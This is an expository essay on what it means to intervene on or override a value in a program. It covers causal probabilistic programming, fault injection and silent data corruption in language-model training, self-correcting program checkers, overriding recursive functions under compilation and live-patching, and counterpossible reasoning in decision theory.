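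If `do` were a macro, we could expand this test into a program without `do` that still contained `later` or `now`. Both versions would have to give the same result, since the two expressions behave the same in every program without `do`. But the results are 1 and 0, so no such macro exists. The proof follows a method that Matthias Felleisen developed for comparing programming languages. Counterfactuals are still possible without `do`, because a programmer can always write the actual and altered versions of a program by hand, but no macro can produce the altered version by a local change that leaves the rest of the code alone.

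The theorem matters beyond language design because programmers and compilers routinely store a result to avoid computing it twice. This is harmless in ordinary code without side effects, but it can change the answer once someone can intervene. As the first section showed, overriding `f` doesn't affect a line that computes `3 * 3` instead of calling `f(3)`. Those two expressions were arguably never equivalent, since an ordinary program could tell them apart by defining `f` differently. But `later` and `now` can't be told apart this way, because they contain no names that the surrounding program could redefine.

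So two programs that are behaviourally equivalent, meaning they give the same output for every input, may still respond differently to an intervention. To predict the response, one needs to know which variables the code reads and when.

### Values without a name

Tavares and colleagues acknowledge that OmegaC can't intervene on a variable inside a function if that variable is out of scope where the intervention is written, or on a value that has no name, such as `x + 2` in `2 * (x + 2)`. One can always rewrite the program to expose the value, but they say that doing so automatically would take "an entirely different mechanism".

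Their simulation of a diabetic patient includes such a rewrite. The patient's state is a variable inside a function that calculates it in small time steps. To ask what would have happened if the patient had eaten more at a certain time, they add another function, τ, which receives the state at each step and, in an ordinary run, returns it unchanged. They add τ only so that `do` has a named function to replace with one that increases the food at the chosen time.

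The 9 that `f(3)` returns in the line `y = f(3) + 1` also has no name. If we split the line into `s = f(3)` and `y = s + 1`, we can set `s` to 10, which makes `y` 11 and leaves `x` at 9. In ChiRho, the extra name is unnecessary because the `intervene` command acts on a value where it occurs. A programmer can wrap the command around a function call and replace whatever the call returns.

In a version of OmegaC for the language Julia, random variables are also functions of ω, and intervening on one means overriding that function. Julia is eager, so the system can't use retroactive updating. Instead, it runs the code for one random variable while intercepting its calls to another. If Y is X + 5 and we set X to 10, every call to X from Y returns 10, so Y is always 15. The programmer can't intervene on the 5 without first turning it into a function that always returns 5.

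Wang, Stein and colleagues, in *Typed Abstractions for Causal Probabilistic Programming*, consider OmegaC's unusual evaluation strategy a drawback, and rebuild the core of ChiRho in Haskell without it. A model has to declare its intervention points, the places where interventions may occur, and the type of value that each accepts. In their example, a car needs both fuel, which it has with probability 0.8, and a working battery, which it has with probability 0.9. The car didn't start, and the question is whether it would have started if someone had refuelled it. The probability that the car fails to start is 0.28, and the probability that it fails to start with a working battery is 0.18, so the answer is 0.18/0.28 = 9/14, or about 64%. The model declares fuel as an intervention point but not the battery, so asking the same question about a new battery would require changing the model.

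## Injected faults and the checks that expose them

In fault injection, an engineer deliberately corrupts a value during a run to see how the system responds. The value may be in a register (a small storage slot inside the processor), in a memory cell, or returned by a function. For example, a tester can make every memory request fail even though plenty of memory is left. The system may detect the error and stop, or it may recover. If it continues and produces a wrong answer without warning, engineers call this silent data corruption.

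A fault model specifies what goes wrong, where, and for how long. A common one flips individual bits. The number 9 is 00001001 in eight binary digits. Flipping the second digit from the right gives 00001011, which is 11, and flipping the leftmost gives 137. Turning 9 into 10 takes two flips.

A transient fault affects one computation and is gone when the machine repeats it, so it resembles the dated interventions of Gladyshev and colleagues. An intermittent fault comes and goes. A permanent fault, such as a memory cell stuck at 1, holds a variable fixed in Icard's sense. A permanent fault in the circuit that multiplies is more like an override, because the same multiplication may give the same wrong result every time.

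### Corrupting a language model's training

Silent corruption is a particular worry when training large language models, because many chips run for a long time and each step builds on the one before. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the developers of Google's Gemini that such corruption could affect training every week or two. In each training step, the network processes some text (the forward pass), which gives a measure of its error called the loss. It then works backwards to calculate how to adjust its parameters (the backward pass).

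Xia and colleagues injected transient faults into the training of two small models. In 1% of the training steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 of the numbers that one component of the network had just computed. They injected no faults into the stored parameters. They then compared the loss with that of fault-free runs.

The faults that caused the biggest jumps in the loss did not do the most lasting damage. Most of the large jumps faded as training continued. Corrupting the queries and keys, which determine how much each word draws on the others, barely moved the loss at first but left some of the largest differences at the end.

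They therefore designed a system that computes the queries and keys twice and compares short summaries of the two results. Checking everything this way would take a lot of compute, so for the rest of the forward pass the system only checks a few layers for numbers that grow much more on one chip than on the others. If either check raises an alarm, the system discards the step and repeats it. They tested this on two larger models, with 403 forward-pass faults in each run.

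| Numbers corrupted per fault | Faults detected, Llama 3.2-1B | Faults detected, Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 175 (43%) | 165 (41%) |
| 1,000 | 338 (84%) | 279 (69%) |
| 100,000 | 348 (86%) | 316 (78%) |

The system raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps without faults. It missed 797 faults, none of them in the queries and keys, where recomputing caught every injected fault.

The misses did little harm when each fault corrupted only 10 numbers. Llama's final loss was within 0.0001 of the loss without faults, compared with 0.017 above it without protection. Much of the improvement came from a third measure, which makes faults in the backward pass less harmful instead of detecting them. Each number is stored with an exponent. Flipping one of the exponent's bits from 0 to 1 can multiply the number by 256 or far more, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. The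 numbers in the backward pass are usually tiny, so the bits that matter most are often 0. The system multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the results by 2¹⁵ afterwards. The adjustments to the network stay the same, but more of the flips shrink a number instead of enlarging it.

The researchers switched the faults off whenever the system repeated a step, which favors the repair procedure because the repeat always came out right. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) also recommends recomputing the latest step, but only after an adjustment that looks harmful. When Xia and colleagues tried that approach on Llama with 10 corrupted numbers per fault, the final loss was still 0.011 too high.

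### Duplicates, votes and checksums

The simplest way to expose a corrupted value is to compute it again. Suppose a program stores `f(3)` in `x`, where `f` is the squaring function, then calls `f(3)` again and compares the results. If a fault has changed `x` to 10, the second call still returns 9, so the results differ and the program can stop. Compilers can add such checks by duplicating individual instructions.

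If two copies of a variable differ, the program can detect the fault but can't tell which copy is correct. With three copies, it can take a majority vote. If the copies are 10, 9 and 9, it continues with 9, and the corrupted value doesn't affect the result.

A checksum is a cheaper kind of duplicate, in which the program recomputes a summary instead of every value. Suppose it multiplies the inputs 5 and 6 by two rows of weights:

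- 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17
- 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39

Adding up each column of weights gives a third row, 4 and 6. Multiplying this row by the inputs gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56, which equals the sum of the outputs, 17 + 39. If a fault changes the 17 to 18, the outputs add up to 57 and no longer match the 56. With a thousand rows of weights, the check requires computing one extra row, instead of the thousand needed to repeat the calculation.

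All these methods rely on the fault leaving at least part of the second computation unaffected. Xia and colleagues assume that a transient fault won't corrupt both copies in the same way, which seems reasonable. But if we override `f` so that every call `f(3)` returns 10, the two copies agree, and a vote among three is unanimous.

Intel's Pentium chip had a real error of this kind in the 1990s. It divided using a table, and Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, explains that five entries were missing. As a result, the chip gave inaccurate answers for 1,738 pairs of single-precision numbers, or about one random division in 40 billion. Repeating one of these divisions on the same chip would have given the same inaccurate answer, but multiplying that answer by the divisor would have exposed the error.

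### Five controllers that always agree

Voting makes a system robust by ensuring that no single component matters. In *Demystifying Dependence*, Koppel and Jackson (2020) imagine a robot that turns left or right at each step according to a majority vote of five controllers. The five programs use different algorithms but always give the same answer. Changing any one program's answer leaves the vote at four to one, so the robot turns the same way. This raises the question of whether the robot depends on any of the programs.

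Koppel and Jackson answer that the robot's moves depend on any three of the controllers together. If three had voted the other way, the robot would have turned the other way, but changing only two votes isn't enough. Each controller is just part of a group that the robot depends on. Halpern's 2015 definition of causes gives the same answer. Koppel and Jackson's own formal definition gives an answer closer to that of an earlier definition by Halpern and Pearl. Under that earlier definition, each controller is a cause but has a responsibility of only 1/3, because three votes have to change.

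More generally, they argue that the question "does A depend on B?" is incomplete unless one specifies which property of A is at issue and which changes to B are permitted. In their example, a company puts a wrapper around an analytics library so that its app won't depend on the library. The app's functions don't depend on it, since the company can swap the library by rewriting only the wrapper. But the app's bandwidth use still depends on the library, which is why the company wanted to swap it. Similarly, if the robot waits for all five votes before it moves, the timing of its turn depends on each controller, even though the direction doesn't.

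A robot depends on every one of its controllers if we allow a controller to be replaced with one that crashes the whole robot, but not if we rule out crashes. Programmers often disagree about dependence because they make different assumptions about which changes are allowed, and these assumptions usually aren't written in the code.

Koppel and Jackson apply the same idea to a method of sending files. The sender computes a checksum of the original file, the receiver computes one of the copy and sends it back, and if the two don't match, the sender starts again. A finished copy will be correct even if there are faults anywhere except in computing and comparing the checksums, as long as we also exclude the case where one fault corrupts the copy and another happens to change the returned checksum to the value the sender expects. If we allowed that combination, the correctness of the copy would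 depend on the network.

Some interventions are suspect because they change one value without changing another that should match it. Suppose a program stores each piece of text along with its length, and it seems to crash when the text is longer than 1,000 characters. To test whether the length causes the crash, we might set the stored length to 1,001. The program would then crash regardless of the original bug, because the stored length would no longer match the text. Koppel and Jackson would permit only changes that keep the two consistent, so we would also have to supply a text of 1,001 characters. There are many such texts, and the result may depend on which one we choose.

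The five controllers are all instances of one function, since they compute the same answer. Changing the function's value in every instance would turn the robot, but no single line of code does that. Somebody has to find at least three controllers and change each in its own way. The controllers may have a common specification, and Koppel and Jackson say that pieces of code that have to change together may all depend on something abstract, such as the description of a file format. However, only the controllers' correctness depends on the specification. If we rewrote only the specification, the controllers might no longer count as correct, but the robot would turn the same way as before.

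### Checking a program with its own answers

Repeating a computation doesn't reveal a mistake in the program itself, because the program makes the mistake again. In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a theory of how to catch such mistakes. Suppose that a program P is supposed to compute a function f, and we want to know whether its answer for a particular input x is right. A program checker for f may call P on x and on other inputs, and must satisfy two conditions:

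- If P is correct for every input, the checker almost always accepts its answer for x.
- If P's answer for x is wrong, the checker almost always rejects it.

The checker also has to be simpler than any known way of computing f. Otherwise it could compute f(x) itself, and there would be no more reason to trust the checker than P. For example, finding a square root takes some work, but checking an answer takes only one multiplication.

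Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, used a faulty program to correct its own answers. A self-tester estimates whether a program is right for most inputs. If so, a self-corrector uses the program to compute the right answer for any input with high probability. This works only for certain classes of function, according to the lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions*. The standard example is linear functions, for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

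The function f(x) = 7x modulo 11 multiplies x by 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 11. For example, 7 × 4 = 28 = 2 × 11 + 6, so f(4) = 6. The inputs also wrap around at 11, so f(4 + 8) = f(1).

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |

Now we override f(4) with 1 and leave everything else alone. Since f is supposed to be linear, f(4) should equal f(4 + r) − f(r) for any r. With r = 1, that is f(5) − f(1) = 2 − 7 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11. The overwritten value enters the calculation for only two choices of r. If r = 0, we get f(4) − f(0) = 1, and if r = 4, we get f(8) − f(4) = 1 − 1 = 0. The other nine choices give 6, the original value of f(4).

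So a single random r recovers the right answer with probability 9/11 (82%). If we draw three values of r and take a majority vote, the probability rises to 91%, and with more draws we can make it as close to 100% as we like. Unlike a vote among copies of the same call, this vote works against an override, because the calls use different inputs and only some of them encounter the overwritten value.

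The method works for other inputs too, because r and x + r are each equally likely to be any of the 11 numbers, whatever x is. If a program is wrong for a fraction ε of its inputs, each of the two calls is wrong with probability ε, so both are right with probability at least 1 − 2ε. Feigenbaum and Fortnow define this property in general in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*. A function f is random-self-reducible if one can efficiently compute f(x), with high probability, from the values of f at random inputs, where the distribution of each random input depends only on the length of x. Feigenbaum, Fortnow and Laplante (1998) note in *On coherence, random-self-reducibility, and self-correction* that every such function has a self-corrector.

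The Pentium's faulty division was well suited to correction because it was right for nearly all inputs. Apart from rounding, a/b equals (3a)/(3b), so a program can usually avoid a pair of numbers that the chip divides incorrectly by dividing another pair with the same quotient. Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, proposed building checkers and correctors into hardware and software to guard against such errors.

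### What else has to change

We can test whether a function is linear by picking x and y at random and checking whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). If f(4) is overwritten, 28 of the 121 possible pairs fail this check, so twenty random tests would all miss the change only about 0.5% of the time.

However, a program that computes 3x instead of 7x passes all of these tests, because they only check whether the outputs are consistent with each other, and the outputs of any linear function are. It also gives f(4) = 1, because 3 × 4 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. To catch this fault, the tester needs at least one correct value other than f(0), such as f(1) = 7.

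If we want f(4) to be 1 in every instance, the expression `f(5) - f(1)`, taken modulo 11, should also be 1, because it computes f(4) without calling it. The same is true of f(4 + r) − f(r) for every other r, so adding 4 to the input must always add 1 to the output. Starting from f(0) = 0, we get f(4) = 1, f(8) = 2, f(1) = 3 (because 8 + 4 wraps around to 1), f(5) = 4, and so on through all 11 inputs. The result is 3x, the only linear function with f(4) = 1. It differs from 7x for every input except 0, so changing f(4) in every instance requires changing ten outputs.

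In the earlier case there was exactly one linear function to choose, but modulo 12 there may be none or several. Multiplying by 7 gives f(4) = 4, because 28 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 12. No linear function has f(4) = 1, because every multiple of 4 leaves a remainder of 0, 4 or 8. If we ask for f(4) = 8 instead, we can multiply by 2, 5, 8 or 11, and linearity doesn't determine which.

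Three squared has the same problem. Feigenbaum and Fortnow describe a similar method for polynomials, which are sums of powers of the input. For the squaring function, the method computes f(3) as 3f(4) − 3f(5) + f(6), which is 48 − 75 + 36 = 9. The table compares this with the other ways of recomputing `x`. Changing `x` to 10 goes unnoticed if the recomputed value is also 10.

| Change to the program | `x` | `f(3)` called again | `3 + 3 + 3` | `3*f(4) - 3*f(5) + f(6)` |
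|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite `x` with 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Override every call `f(3)` with 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Also set the result of `3 + 3 + 3` to 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Make `f` return n² + 1 for every n | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

In the third row, we changed two instances of three squared but missed another. The fourth row makes the outputs of `f` consistent with each other but changes all of them. Other quadratics also give 10 for 3, but two different quadratics agree on at most two inputs, so any such replacement changes nearly every output.

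An override is still well defined. A program in which f(4) returns 1 still runs, and if nothing in it relies on f being linear, a conflict may never appear. The conflict arises when we also want the other outputs to stay the same and the rule connecting the outputs to hold.

### Functions with unrelated outputs

If someone fills a table by tossing a coin for each entry, knowing one entry doesn't help predict the others. Overwriting an entry breaks no rule connecting the entries, and the new table could equally well have come from the coin tosses. The argument about 7x therefore doesn't apply to functions defined by such tables.

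In *Coherent functions and program checkers*, Yao called a function coherent if its value at one point can be worked out from its values at other points. A yes-or-no problem is coherent if one can efficiently determine the answer for x by asking about inputs other than x. Efficiency is essential because, with unlimited time, one could always compute the answer from scratch. Some problems that computers can solve with enough time and memory are provably not coherent.

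A function can be coherent without having a self-corrector. One example is the function that decides whether a formula of propositional logic can be true. Setting the formula's first variable to true gives one shorter formula, and setting it to false gives another. The original can be true exactly when at least one of the shorter ones can, so if we override the answer for the original, it conflicts with the answers for the shorter two. But the shorter formulas aren't random, so a program that is wrong for only a few inputs might be wrong for those two.

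Feigenbaum and Fortnow prove that this problem and the other NP-complete problems are not random-self-reducible with questions chosen in advance, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of classes of apparently harder and harder problems. It collapses if the classes are all the same from some point on, which most experts think is very unlikely. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005), in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, reach the same conclusion about self-correctors that choose their questions in advance, provided that the random inputs on which the faulty program is mostly right can be generated efficiently.

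Suppose a function makes choices for an agent that ranks its options and always picks the higher one. If it picks tea over coffee and coffee over water, it must also pick tea over water, so changing only this last choice conflicts with the other two. But a function with only one possible input has no other outputs for an override to conflict with. Only another computation of the same choice can contradict the override, such as a program that works out the choice by interpreting the function's code.

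## Overriding a function everywhere it is computed

Whether anything in a program can contradict an override depends partly on what the override covers. "Make `f` return 10" sounds like a complete instruction, but a programmer who had to carry it out would need to know three more things:

- whether one call to `f` should return 10 or every call
- whether `f` should return 10 for one input or for all of them
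- whether the change covers only calls to `f` by name or any code that computes the same value

The squaring function hides some of this, because it never calls itself. A recursive function does. The usual example is the factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
def fact(n):
    if n == 0:
        return 1
    return n * fact(n - 1)
```

To compute `fact(5)`, the interpreter calls `fact(4)`, which calls `fact(3)`, and so on down to `fact(0)`, which returns 1. The other calls then finish in reverse order and return 1, 2, 6, 24 and 120.

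### Inside calls and outside calls

Suppose we want `fact(3)` to return 10 instead of 6. If we override every call to `fact(3)`, then `fact(4)` returns 4 × 10 = 40 and `fact(5)` returns 5 × 40 = 200. If we override only the calls from outside the function, `x = fact(3)` sets `x` to 10, but `fact(5)` still returns 120, because the call to `fact(3)` inside it runs the ordinary code and returns 6.

One can also override the inside calls and miss the outside ones, which can easily happen by accident in Python. Testers often patch a function, meaning that they temporarily replace it with a stand-in. According to the documentation of *unittest.mock*, a Python library for patching, a name has to be patched where the code looks it up. Suppose `maths.py` defines `fact` and `report.py` imports it. Each file now has its own name `fact`, and both names refer to the same function. Our stand-in returns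 10 for the input 3 and passes every other input to the original code.

If we patch the name in `report.py`, calls from that file go to the stand-in, but recursive calls don't, because the original code looks up `fact` in `maths.py`. If we patch the name in `maths.py` instead, calls from `report.py` still go to the original code, but its recursive calls go to the stand-in. A call to `fact(3)` from `report.py` therefore runs the original code and returns 3 × 2 = 6, but when `report.py` calls `fact(5)`, the recursive call to `fact(3)` goes through the stand-in.

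| Name patched | `fact(3)` called from `report.py` | `fact(5)` called from `report.py` |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 120 |
| In `report.py` only | 10 | 120 |
| In `maths.py` only | 6 | 200 |
| Both | 10 | 200 |

In the third row, three factorial is 6 when `report.py` calls the function directly and 10 when the program uses it to compute five factorial. All four programs run without errors.

Some languages let the programmer state explicitly which calls to override. The sample code for AspectJ (2004), an extension of Java, includes a program that watches a factorial function and prints, for each recursive call, the call that made it and the outermost call. For the `fact(3)` inside `fact(5)`, it prints 3-4 and 3@5. A programmer could use the same kind of conditions to override `fact(3)` only when it is part of computing `fact(5)`.

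AspectJ can intercept a function either where other code calls it or where its own code starts to run. A programmer known as dougo discovered the difference by building a factorial entirely out of interceptions, one returning 1 for the input 0 and the other returning n × `fact(n-1)` for other inputs. When they intercepted calls, AspectJ caught `fact(5)` but not the `fact(4)` in the replacement code, and the program stopped with an error. The program printed 120 after they switched to intercepting the function's execution.

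According to *Semantic Constraints*, a Common Lisp compiler may assume that when a function calls its own name, the call refers to the same definition, but it doesn't have to. Suppose we save the old `fact` and give its name to a stand-in that returns 10 for 3 and uses the old code for every other input. If the compiler has tied the old code's recursive calls to the old definition, `fact(5)` is 120. If the name is looked up on each call, `fact(5)` is 200. The programmer can prevent the assumption by declaring the function `notinline`, but the language rules don't define what happens if someone replaces the function while it is running.

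### Why the answer is 200

If we make `fact` return 10 for every input, `fact(5)` is 10 and no multiplication takes place. Overriding it only for the input 3 is more interesting because the rest of the definition still applies, and it is closer to what decision theorists need. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes Yudkowsky and Soares's theory as supposing that a function that in fact outputs A for input X outputs B instead. There is no accepted way to work out what follows from such a supposition in general, but there is one for a recursive function whose calls we override by name.

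To avoid defining `fact` in terms of itself, we can treat its recursive definition as a procedure that takes any table of inputs and outputs, even one with wrong or blank entries, and returns a new table. In the new table, the entry for 0 is 1, and the entry for every other n is n times the old entry for n − 1. If that old entry is blank, the new entry for n is blank too. A table that the procedure returns unchanged is called a fixed point.

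To find a fixed point, we start with a blank table and apply the procedure repeatedly. The first round fills in the entry for 0, the second adds the entry for 1, and so on. No round erases or changes earlier entries, so we can combine the entries from all rounds into one table. This table is the least fixed point, called "least" because every fixed point contains at least these entries.

The factorial definition has another fixed point, which also assigns 0 to every negative number. This satisfies the definition because n times 0 is 0. But a program computing `fact(-1)` calls `fact(-2)`, then `fact(-3)`, and never reaches an answer. The least fixed point leaves these entries blank, so it contains exactly the results the program can compute. Dana Scott developed the general theory, called domain theory, in the early 1970s.

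To override every call `fact(3)`, we add the line "if n is 3, return 10" to the definition. The new procedure writes 10 in the entry for 3, whatever table we give it.

| Round | New entries, original definition | New entries, with the override |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `fact(0)` = 1 | `fact(0)` = 1, `fact(3)` = 10 |
| 2 | `fact(1)` = 1 | `fact(1)` = 1, `fact(4)` = 40 |
| 3 | `fact(2)` = 2 | `fact(2)` = 2, `fact(5)` = 200 |
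| 4 | `fact(3)` = 6 | `fact(6)` = 1,200 |
| 5 | `fact(4)` = 24 | `fact(7)` = 8,400 |
| 6 | `fact(5)` = 120 | `fact(8)` = 67,200 |

With the override, the entry for 3 no longer depends on the entry for 2, so `fact(5)` appears three rounds earlier. The altered definition determines its value, 200, without any further decisions.

The same method works for any recursive function that only computes a value. Adding a permanent entry can't make the procedure erase anything, so the altered definition always has exactly one least fixed point, even though equations in general can have several solutions or none. Some entries may stay blank, which means the program never halts on those inputs. An override can also fill in entries that were blank before. If we override `fact(-3)` to return 7, then `fact(-2)` is −2 × 7 = −14 and `fact(-1)` is 14, while `fact(-4)` still runs forever.

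These overrides also obey composition, the rule that the program about Alf's neighbours broke. If we override `fact(3)` with 10, `fact(4)` becomes 40. If we then override `fact(4)` with 40 as well, no other entry changes. The neighbours' program could behave differently after such an override because it read a variable before writing it. A function that stores nothing between calls gives the same results whether it computes a value or we supply that same value.

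### A loop with no three factorial in it

We can also compute a factorial without recursion:

```
r = 1
for i in [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]:
    r = r * i
```

The variable `r` takes the values 1, 2, 6, 24 and 120. After the third multiplication it contains three factorial, even though `fact` never appears in the code. If we count this as an instance and set `r` to 10 at that point, the loop continues with 40 and 200, the same values the recursive version gives.

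If we reverse the list, so that the loop multiplies by 5 first and by 1 last, `r` takes the values 5, 20, 60, 120 and 120. The loop never computes three factorial, because it never multiplies 3, 2 and 1 together separately from the rest, so there is no 6 to override and the result stays 120. To get 200, we would have to change the result of 60 × 2 or 120 × 1, and "three factorial is 10" gives us no reason to change either.

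Programmers don't always know which version their computer is running, because the compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, often rearranges the calculation to make it faster. LLVM is a widely used set of compiler tools. Its *TailRecursionElimination.cpp* turns the function described in its comments as the "typical naive factorial" into a loop with an accumulator, a variable that collects the product. For `fact(5)`, the accumulator takes the values 5, 20, 60, 120 and 120, as in the downward loop. A test in Apple's *accum_recursion.ll* applies this step to a recursive factorial and checks that the resulting loop contains no calls.

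The result therefore depends on whether we override the function before or after compiling it. If we add "if n is 3, return 10" to the source code and then compile, the program returns 200, because a correct compiler preserves what the source code computes. If we compile first and then intercept every call to `fact(3)`, the program returns 120, because the compiled `fact(5)` no longer calls `fact(3)`.

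An override in the source code can even stop the compiler from making the loop. LLVM can convert some functions that double their previous value at each step into loops. But its comments include an example it can't yet convert, a function that returns 1 for the input 1 and 10 for the input 10, because the loop needs a single starting value and this function has two.

According to the manual for GCC, another compiler, a programmer can stop a program compiled without optimization between two statements, assign a new value to any variable, and get exactly the results expected from the source code. Unoptimized code is therefore the natural place to try interventions, though most software people use is optimized.

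### Copies and stored results

Engineers face a practical version of this problem when they replace a faulty function in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, without restarting the computer. They need the repair to take effect everywhere. Red Hat's *Compiler considerations* explains how compilers make this difficult.

The most common obstacle is inlining, in which the compiler copies a function's code into the code that calls it. Replacing the original function doesn't change these copies, so the engineer has to replace the caller too. Compilers also create clones of a function for particular arguments. In Red Hat's example, a kernel function that counts the processors in a set has separate clones for two specific sets. A compiler could also clone `fact` for the input 3, or compute the result in advance and replace the call with 6.

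Compilers can also merge functions that have equivalent code. Suppose a program contains `fact` and a second function, `orderings`, which calculates how many ways n books can be arranged on a shelf. The answer is n factorial, so the two functions may well have the same code. Overriding `fact(3)` also changes what `orderings(3)` returns if the compiler merges them, but not otherwise.

To keep track of the copies, Zhao (2018), in *GCC support for live-patching*, proposed that the compiler list each function's "impacted functions", which are the functions it changed using the first function's code or information from it. The engineer starts with the functions that the repair alters, adds their impacted functions, then adds the impacted functions of those, and so on until the list stops growing. Like the calculation of `fact(5)`, this builds up a least fixed point from a small start.

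Red Hat warns that a small change to one function may require updates to dozens of others. To reduce that number, Zhao proposed switching off some optimizations, which makes the program slower. Having fewer functions to update matters most for systems that patch thousands of running processes at once, because each process needs its own copy of every page of memory that the patch changes.

The lists work because the compiler records what it did with the code. They cover copies it made from one source, but not a factorial function that another programmer wrote independently in a different file.

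If a program saves the results of `fact` in a table, the effect of an override depends on when each result was computed. If the program computed `fact(5)` before we overrode `fact(3)`, the table contains 120, and later calls return it without reaching `fact(3)`. If the program first computes `fact(5)` during the override, it saves 200 and keeps returning it after we remove the override. Tavares and colleagues used the same difference between storing and recomputing to prove that `do` can't be a macro.

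### Recognising an instance

To override three factorial wherever a system computes it, we need a criterion for what counts as an instance. The simplest is that the code must match character for character. This is easy to check and covers identical copies of `fact` in different parts of a program. But it misses both loops, and even a copy of `fact` with `n` renamed to `k`.

Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes a case where this matters. Two agents that run the same deterministic program play a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

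If we override the program's output in both agents, cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 1, so it's better to cooperate. If we override it in only one agent, defecting always gives that agent 1 more, whatever the other does. Renaming a variable in the opponent's program therefore switches the recommendation from cooperating to defecting under the same-code criterion, even though the opponent acts as before. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognise its own algorithm in an opponent written in another programming language, or disguised in some other way.

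If we ignored only the names of variables, we could miss copies whose lines are in a different order. It seems more promising to ignore the code and require only behavioural equivalence, meaning the same output for every input. For whole numbers from 0 upwards, the recursive factorial and both loops meet this requirement once we rewrite the loops to accept any n.

We can't always decide whether two programs are equivalent in this sense. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, such as returning the factorial of every input, as opposed to properties of its code, such as containing a loop, which we can check by reading. If some programs compute functions with a given property and others don't, then no procedure can determine for every program whether its function has that property.

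To see why, suppose we had a procedure that could recognise every program equivalent to `fact`. We take any program `P` and write a new one:

```
def Q(n):
    P()
    return fact(n)
```

If `P` halts, `Q` discards its result and returns the factorial of `n`, so `Q` is equivalent to `fact`. If `P` runs forever, `Q` never returns, so it isn't equivalent to `fact`. We could therefore use our procedure to determine whether `P` halts, for any `P`. That would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable.

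The argument works for other properties too if we replace `fact` in the last line with a function that has the property. If functions that never return anything also have the property, we apply the argument to the opposite property instead.

Despite Rice's theorem, we can still recognise particular instances, such as the two loops. The theorem also doesn't apply to programs that always halt and accept only a limited range of inputs, because we can try every input. When the range is unlimited, testing can reveal a difference but can't rule one out. For instance, the factorial in Apple's test file stores its numbers in 32 bits. It agrees with the Python version for every input from 0 to 12, but 13 factorial is 6,227,020,800, which doesn't fit in 32 bits, so the function returns 1,932,053,504.

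### Equivalence that someone can prove

Two programs are provably equivalent if a stated formal theory proves that their outputs are equal. A common choice of theory is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. For the downward loop, we can prove that after multiplying n, n − 1 and so on down to k, `r` equals n!/(k − 1)!. With n = 5 and k = 3, that is 120/2 = 60. When k reaches 1, the divisor is 0!, which equals 1, so `r` is n!.

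A computer can list all the proofs in such a theory one after another, so it will eventually find a proof of equivalence if there is one. If there isn't, the search may never end. Some equivalent programs have no proof, as this example shows:

```
def careful(n):
    if one of the first n proofs in Peano arithmetic shows that 0 = 1:
        return 0
    return fact(n)
```

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, no proof in it shows that 0 = 1, so `careful` always returns the factorial. But proving this in Peano arithmetic would amount to proving the theory's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if the theory is consistent. A stronger theory can prove it, so whether `careful` is an instance depends on the theory we choose.

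| Compared with `fact`, for whole numbers from 0 upwards | Same code | Provably equivalent in Peano arithmetic | Behaviourally equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | yes | yes | yes |
| Copy with `n` renamed | no | yes | yes |
| Upward or downward loop | no | yes | yes |
| `careful` | no | no | yes |
| 32-bit factorial | no | no | no |

The downward loop is an instance of the factorial function under both kinds of equivalence. But it doesn't compute three factorial on the way to five factorial, so it has no such value to override. To apply the override, we would have to decide whether the loop should return 120 or 200 for 5, and then replace the whole loop.

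### Agreement by accident

Behavioural equivalence may not be the right relation even where we can establish it. In the table, we compared whole functions, but the override concerns a single value, `fact(3)`, a computation with no inputs left to vary. Behavioural equivalence means giving the same output for every input, so two computations without inputs are equivalent whenever they give the same output.

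Suppose a program about insects has the line `legs = 2 * 3`. The result is 6, which is also the value of three factorial, `fact(3)`. If having the same value makes the line an instance of computing three factorial, then overriding three factorial with 10 gives every insect ten legs. Requiring the two computations to be provably equivalent doesn't exclude the line, because running both and comparing the results already amounts to a proof.

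We could require the whole functions to be equivalent before we override any single value. This would exclude `legs`, which isn't part of a function that returns factorials. But it would also exclude the line `ways = 3 * 2 * 1`, written by a programmer who worked out by hand how many ways there are to arrange three books, and that line does seem to be an instance. The two lines differ in why someone wrote them, which neither criterion takes into account.

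Accidental agreement between outputs can lead an agent to choose badly. Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that always cooperates, and the agent's decision function also returns "cooperate". If we compare only these single values, the opponent counts as an instance of the agent's decision. Overriding the decision with "defect" would then make both players defect, for a payoff of 1. Cooperating gives 2, so it looks better, although the agent could have defected and got 3.

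If the agent's function returns "defect" instead, the outputs differ and the opponent isn't an instance. Overriding the decision then changes only the agent's own move, and defecting is correctly rated higher, by 3 to 2. Either choice looks right once it is made, because whether the opponent is an instance depends on what the agent chooses.

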